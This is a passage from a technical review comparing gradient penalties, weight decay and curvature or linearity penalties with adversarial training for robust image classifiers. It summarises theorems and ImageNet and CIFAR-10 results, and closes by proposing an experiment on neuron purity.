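| Gradient penalty, coefficient 1.2 | −6.4 | −39 |
| Gradient penalty, coefficient 0.5 | 2 | −7.5 |

A penalty whose coefficient equals the attack radius would prevent the network from learning either feature. For cubic activations, the penalty suppresses a feature if the coefficient is more than a third of the feature's strength. In this example, any coefficient between 0.33 and 0.67, such as 0.5, would therefore let the robust feature grow and suppress the other from the beginning. A penalty on the squared gradient norm would do little at this stage because it grows with the sixth power of the weights, so the non-robust feature would probably grow faster, as in clean training.

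The mismatch largely disappears once the activation becomes linear. When $A$ exceeds 0.5, the penalty lets the robust feature grow at a rate of $2-1.2=0.8$. The real attack gives the same rate once $A$ reaches 1.25, because the attacked input is then also in the linear part. When $B$ exceeds 1, the penalty shrinks the non-robust feature at a rate of 3, while a full-strength attack only stops its growth. Starting with a coefficient of 0.5 and raising it to 1.2 once $A$ is large enough could therefore avoid the problem.

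Li and Li assume in their theorems that the robust feature is much stronger than the attack radius. Under that assumption, even a penalty whose coefficient equals the radius would keep the robust feature and suppress the non-robust one.

### No method works inside the lazy ball

In the lazy regime, norm and gradient penalties face the same limit as adversarial training, because the lower bound of Wang and colleagues holds for all weights in the lazy ball. The input gradient there always has length at least $\sqrt d/4$, so no gradient penalty can shrink it below that unless the weights leave the ball. Allen-Zhu and Li's lower bound for linearised networks likewise holds for every choice of coefficients. These theorems show a difference between training regimes, but they don't show that adversarial training can do more than penalties.

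Weight decay could help a network leave the fragile set if it shrinks the random initial weights while the loss maintains the learned changes, though leaving the set does not make the network robust. Suppose the network has 10,000 neurons, $C_0=1$, and weight decay reduces the initial weights to 1% of their size. Each neuron then needs a learned change of just over 0.0001, instead of 0.01, for the theorem to stop applying. In the subspace model, weight decay similarly removes random weights that the loss does not restore. Shrinking all the weights equally would not help, because Wang and colleagues' lower bound also covers rescaled networks.

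Gradient penalties have another problem in linearised networks, whose output has jumps that the input gradient does not measure. Such a network could have small gradients at all its training points and still be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

### Predictions by level of support

| Prediction | Support | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay leaves dense mixtures in place | Proved in the sparse coding model | Training raises the thresholds on a fixed schedule |
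| Weight decay removes random weights along unused input dimensions | Proved for data in a linear subspace | Photographs only roughly fit a subspace |
| No penalty or attack produces a robust network in the lazy ball | Proved for a full-size random start | Requires very wide networks and high-dimensional inputs |
| A very weak $\ell_2$ penalty on weights and thresholds favours a fragile network | Implied for nearly perpendicular data | Assumes exact minimisation |
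| A gradient penalty inside the loss purifies features | Implied in the sparse coding model | Neurons that switch matter at realistic sizes |
| An added gradient penalty also purifies features | Suggested in the sparse coding model | Assumes a fixed firing pattern |
| Small attacks and gradient penalties favour the same classifier | Suggested by a theorem on a related objective | Says nothing about hidden features |
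| A strong gradient penalty suppresses a robust feature that adversarial training keeps | Suggested in the patch model | Applies only to moderately strong features early in training |

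## Do gradient penalties produce the same representations in practice?

Networks trained with gradient penalties can come close to adversarially trained ones in robust accuracy, and their input gradients look much alike. It is unknown whether their hidden features are also alike. The experiments, from 2018 to 2024, measure accuracy, gradients and the overall sensitivity of a hidden layer, none of which shows how pure individual neurons are.

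### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

The closest match at large scale comes from *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. Its main experiments use Swin-B, a vision transformer, on ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes. The training objective is

$$0.8\,L(x)+1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_xL(x)\|_1,\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{4}{255},$$

where $\sigma=0.225$ accounts for the rescaling of pixel values. The first-order formula for $\ell_\infty$ attacks has the same form, but here the penalty is 1.5 times as strong relative to the loss. The comparison network trained on three-step PGD attacks of radius 4/255. The researchers tested both with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes some that don't use gradients:

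| $\ell_\infty$ radius | Clean training | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.2% | 77.8% | 77.2% |
| 1/255 | 0.0% | 72.0% | 72.5% |
| 2/255 | 0.0% | 66.2% | 67.4% |
| 4/255 | 0.0% | 51.6% | 56.1% |

The gap grows with the radius, as expected if the penalty controls only the first-order term. It might be wider at the small radii if the comparison network had trained at those radii. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. The penalty needed five passes through the network per batch instead of eight, and 63% as much computing time.

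The researchers also checked for gradient masking. If small gradients had just misled the attacker, attacks computed on another network should have worked better than direct ones. Instead they worked less well, as the penalised network kept 63.6% accuracy against attacks computed on the adversarially trained network and 54% against the same kind of attack computed on itself.

These results fit the prediction that a gradient penalty can reproduce most of the effects of adversarial training with small attacks. They don't test the patch model's prediction that a strong penalty may suppress a robust feature early in training. Both networks started from a clean-trained checkpoint, so they had already learned useful features, and the researchers raised the penalty gradually over the first five epochs.

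### Why smooth activations matter

Earlier gradient penalties had performed much worse on large datasets, and the activation function seems to be a major reason. The same researchers took a clean-trained ResNet-50, replaced its ReLUs with one of two smooth alternatives, GeLU or SiLU, and briefly retrained it. They then trained each version for 50 epochs with a gradient penalty or PGD attacks. The table gives robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, with clean accuracy in brackets:

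| Activation | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6.8% (16.9%) | 31.6% (59.5%) |
| GeLU | 30.0% (60.3%) | 32.6% (59.3%) |
| SiLU | 30.6% (61.8%) | 33.4% (60.6%) |

A two-layer network shows what goes wrong. With activation $\phi$ and $z_i=\langle w_i,x\rangle-b_i$, the input gradient is

$$\nabla_xf(x)=\sum_i a_i\,\phi'(z_i)\,w_i .$$

Lowering a penalty on this gradient requires differentiating it again with respect to the weights. Part of the result is proportional to $\phi''(z_i)$, which describes how neuron $i$ switches on or off as its weights change. For a ReLU, $\phi''$ is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist. Gradient descent therefore adjusts the weights of active neurons without accounting for which neurons are about to switch, and a step that should lower the penalty may raise it.

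Our calculation for the sparse coding model assumed a fixed firing pattern, and the ReLU result suggests that this assumption matters in practice. However, Allen-Zhu and Li add noise before each ReLU, which makes its average response smooth, so their model may be closer to the GeLU network. The ReLU network also failed at one penalty strength, and a weaker penalty might have given it better clean accuracy. Even smooth networks needed an adaptive optimiser and a very small initial learning rate to train stably.

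### Between the clean image and the attacked one

A gradient penalty acts only at the clean images, where the two Swin networks are nearly indistinguishable. The average length of the loss gradient is 0.31 for both. The average curvature of the loss, measured by the largest second derivative in any direction, is 0.79 for the penalised network and 0.75 for the other. Along the path from a clean image to an attacked one, the penalised network's gradient and curvature grow faster. Its loss also deviates from linearity about twice as much on average within the perturbation ball, though this varies greatly between images.

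*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* gives a formula for how much curvature matters. Suppose that the loss near an image is quadratic, with gradient length $g$ and largest curvature $\nu$, and that it must rise by $c$ before the answer changes. The shortest $\ell_2$ perturbation $r$ that changes the answer then satisfies

$$\|r\|_2\;\ge\;\frac{g}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{g^2}}-1\right).$$

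With $g=c=1$, the guaranteed distance is 1 when the curvature is close to zero and 0.5 when the curvature is 4, so two networks with equal gradients can differ considerably in robustness.

The paper's curvature penalty is the squared difference between the loss gradients at two points a short distance $h$ apart, $\|\nabla_xL(x+hz)-\nabla_xL(x)\|_2^2$, where $z$ is a direction in which the loss curves strongly. In a ReLU network, this difference reflects neurons that switch on or off between the two points, which a gradient penalty at a single point does not. Under 20-step PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255, ResNet-18 reached 36.3% robust accuracy with the curvature penalty and 43.7% with adversarial training. A larger WideResNet reached 41.4% with the penalty and 45.8% with adversarial training.

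A penalty on nonlinearity came out ahead of adversarial training in some tests. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* searches the perturbation ball for the point where the linear approximation is worst,

$$\gamma(x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla_xL(x)\big|,$$

and penalises both this error and the change in loss that the gradient predicts at that point. The networks use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under an attack that tries every wrong class in turn, WideResNet-40-8 reached 52.8% with this penalty, 49.8% with adversarial training and 45.5% with the curvature penalty. Under a weaker attack, adversarial training was slightly ahead of the linearity penalty.

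On ImageNet at a radius of 4/255, a ResNet-152 reached 47.0% robust accuracy with the linearity penalty and 39.7% with adversarial training, on a test set of 1,000 images. Training with the penalty took 7 hours instead of 36, because its search used 2 steps and the attack in adversarial training used 30. At 16/255, both methods reached only about 6% robust accuracy, and the penalty lowered clean accuracy to 51%, compared with 64% for adversarial training.

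In another CIFAR-10 experiment, the researchers penalised $\gamma$ alone and reached 44.5% robust accuracy with a two-step search, while adversarial training with two-step attacks reached zero. Penalising $\gamma$ also indirectly limits the gradient, because the cross-entropy loss is a curved function of the network's outputs. If a perturbation changes the outputs a lot, the loss usually bends, so a nearly linear loss requires outputs that change little.

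These results suggest that gradient penalties lack control over the function away from the clean images, where the firing pattern can change. But the linearity penalty is not evidence that training can work without perturbed inputs, because its search for the worst $\delta$ is itself a short attack.

### Penalising the largest response

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, prove an exact equivalence for networks with several outputs. Let $J(x)$ be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs. Its operator norm is the largest output change that a perturbation of length 1 can cause in the linearised network:

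$$\|J(x)\|_{p,q}=\max_{\|v\|_p\le1}\|J(x)\,v\|_q .$$

If no perturbation within the radius switches a ReLU, then $f(x+\varepsilon v)-f(x)=\varepsilon J(x)v$. An attacker that maximises the $\ell_q$ distance between the outputs on clean and attacked inputs therefore changes the outputs by exactly $\varepsilon\|J(x)\|_{p,q}$. Under the same assumptions, PGD becomes the power method in the limit of large attack steps. The power method is a standard iterative way to find the worst direction $v$.

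With a single output, $J(x)$ has one row and its $(2,2)$ norm is the length of the input gradient, so for the two-class networks in the sparse coding model, penalizing this norm is an ordinary gradient penalty. With many classes the two penalties differ, because the loss gradient reflects only one combination of outputs and may miss the direction of largest change. Roth and colleagues argue that this is why gradient penalties and training on single-step attacks can't protect well against iterative attacks. The later Swin result weakens this argument, since a gradient penalty came within five points of adversarial training on a 1,000-class task.

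Their experiments used a seven-layer convolutional network and WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. They matched the methods in clean accuracy and tested them with ten-step attacks over a range of radii. The operator-norm penalty and adversarial training had nearly the same robust accuracy curves. A third method penalised the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix, which limits how much the layer can stretch any vector. It made the networks barely more robust than clean training did. This fits the prediction that norm penalties don't target the fragile part of the weights, although the theorem for the sparse coding model concerns weight decay rather than singular values.

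Roth and colleagues also examined the last hidden layer, which is more relevant to representations. Adversarial training and the operator-norm penalty both greatly reduced the singular values of the Jacobian from the image to this layer, so its activations changed less when the image changed. Both methods also made neurons less likely to switch on or off near real images, but not near random inputs.

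However, singular values can't show whether neurons are pure, because rotating the hidden layer so that each new neuron is a mixture of the old ones changes the individual features but not the singular values. The similarity between the two methods is also less surprising given that the more numerically stable version of the penalty computes $\|f(x+\varepsilon v)-f(x)\|_2^2$. This requires running the network on a perturbed image, as adversarial training does, and takes as much compute.

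### Image-like gradients without attacks

Robust training changes a network most visibly in its input gradients, which look like noise for a clean-trained classifier but trace the object in the image for an adversarially trained one. According to the purification theory, this is because the gradient of a purified network in the sparse coding model is the sum of the features active in the input, so it resembles the input.

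*Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) found that training with random noise can have the same effect. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, and averaged its output over noisy copies of each image, a method called randomized smoothing. They then altered a photograph in 300 gradient steps to raise its score for a chosen class, up to an $\ell_2$ distance of 40 from the original, or an average change of about 0.10 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. The resulting images resembled the chosen class, as they did for an adversarially trained network, whereas a network trained on clean images produced grainy ones.

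The evidence is purely visual, and some of the effect may come from using the mean gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step, since averaging removes noise from any network's gradient. Averaging a clean-trained network's gradients in the same way would be a useful control. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect a real training effect, because it derives a gradient-alignment objective from training with Gaussian noise.

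Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, measured the perceptual alignment of gradients instead of judging it by eye. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with $\ell_2$ adversarial training, a squared gradient penalty or noisy images, each at many strengths. They compared each network's input gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator that estimates which changes make an image more probable. For each method, the similarity rose with training strength up to an intermediate level, then fell.

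These methods are not independent tests because, as the researchers note, training on enough noisy copies of each image amounts to a gradient penalty. Still, the results show that a network can develop image-like gradients without training on adversarial examples.

Srinivas and colleagues explain them by splitting the gradient into two parts. One part lies along the directions in which real images vary, which they estimated with an autoencoder as 128 of 3,072 dimensions. The other part points away from real images. A gradient penalty shrinks both parts, but the classification loss counteracts this only along the directions in which images vary. The networks should therefore lose sensitivity to other directions first, and they did. With stronger penalties, the networks also became less sensitive to realistic changes, and clean accuracy fell steeply. However, the researchers measured sensitivity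 with random noise, so they did not compare the methods at equal robustness to attacks.

Dense mixtures fit this explanation, but so do other kinds of fragility. In our example with 145 active directions out of a million, nearby inputs vary along those 145 directions. The mixtures put about three quarters of the squared gradient outside them, and purification removes that part. In the subspace model, leftover random weights also point away from the data, and a gradient penalty would shrink them too. We can't distinguish these cases by observing that gradients change from noisy to image-like.

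### How much the gradients reveal

The loss gradients of the two Swin networks track image edges to the same degree. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* reports the correlation, on logarithmic scales, between the size of the loss gradient at each pixel and the strength of the image's edges there. It was 0.57 for both the penalised and the adversarially trained network, and −0.44 for the clean-trained one.

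The networks differed in other ways. The adversarially trained network nearly always had large gradients on clean images it misclassified, while the penalised network often had small ones. Adversarial training also produced many more near-zero gradient values, almost all of them in the green colour channel. Doubling the penalty on the green channel slightly lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Nobody knows what these differences mean for the networks' features.

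Networks can also be trained directly to have image-like gradients. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) found that this made classifiers substantially more robust. In the ImageNet experiments, rewarding Swin-B for class gradients that pointed along the image's edges gave 35.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, without any explicit penalty on the gradient's size. Rewarding only the size of the gradient at each pixel produced gradients that traced the edges but flipped sign rapidly from pixel to pixel. That network was not robust, so a gradient map can look right even when the network is fragile.

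A network's gradient can have the right signs even when its neurons mix features, because the mixtures can cancel between neurons. Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem on adversarial training doesn't rule this out either, so neither gradient penalties nor adversarial training is guaranteed to produce pure neurons.

It is also unclear whether gradient penalties remove non-robust features. Our calculation for the patch model suggested that they suppress such features even more strongly than attacks do, but *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) argues that a penalty on the gradient for a given class can leave non-robust features specific to that class in place.

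### The missing comparison

None of these penalty experiments measures neuron purity, the number of features or superposition. The earlier superposition experiments varied adversarial training or weight decay, but not a gradient penalty.

A decisive experiment would compare features in penalised and adversarially trained networks that are equally robust. The first test could use artificial sparse coding data, where the dictionary is known. One would train copies of the same clean-trained network, with smooth activations, by each method, tuning the strength of each until clean accuracy and robust accuracy match at several radii. One would then measure how much of each neuron's squared weight lies outside its main directions, and how much of that outside part lies along the average label direction $Mw^*$. If both methods shrink the part along $Mw^*$ equally, the penalty purifies features as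 adversarial training does. If only adversarial training shrinks it, the penalised network's robustness must come from something else, such as mixtures that cancel. On photographs, a crosscoder trained on clean and attacked images could count the features in each network and measure their overlaps. Training with several random seeds per method would show how much networks trained the same way differ.
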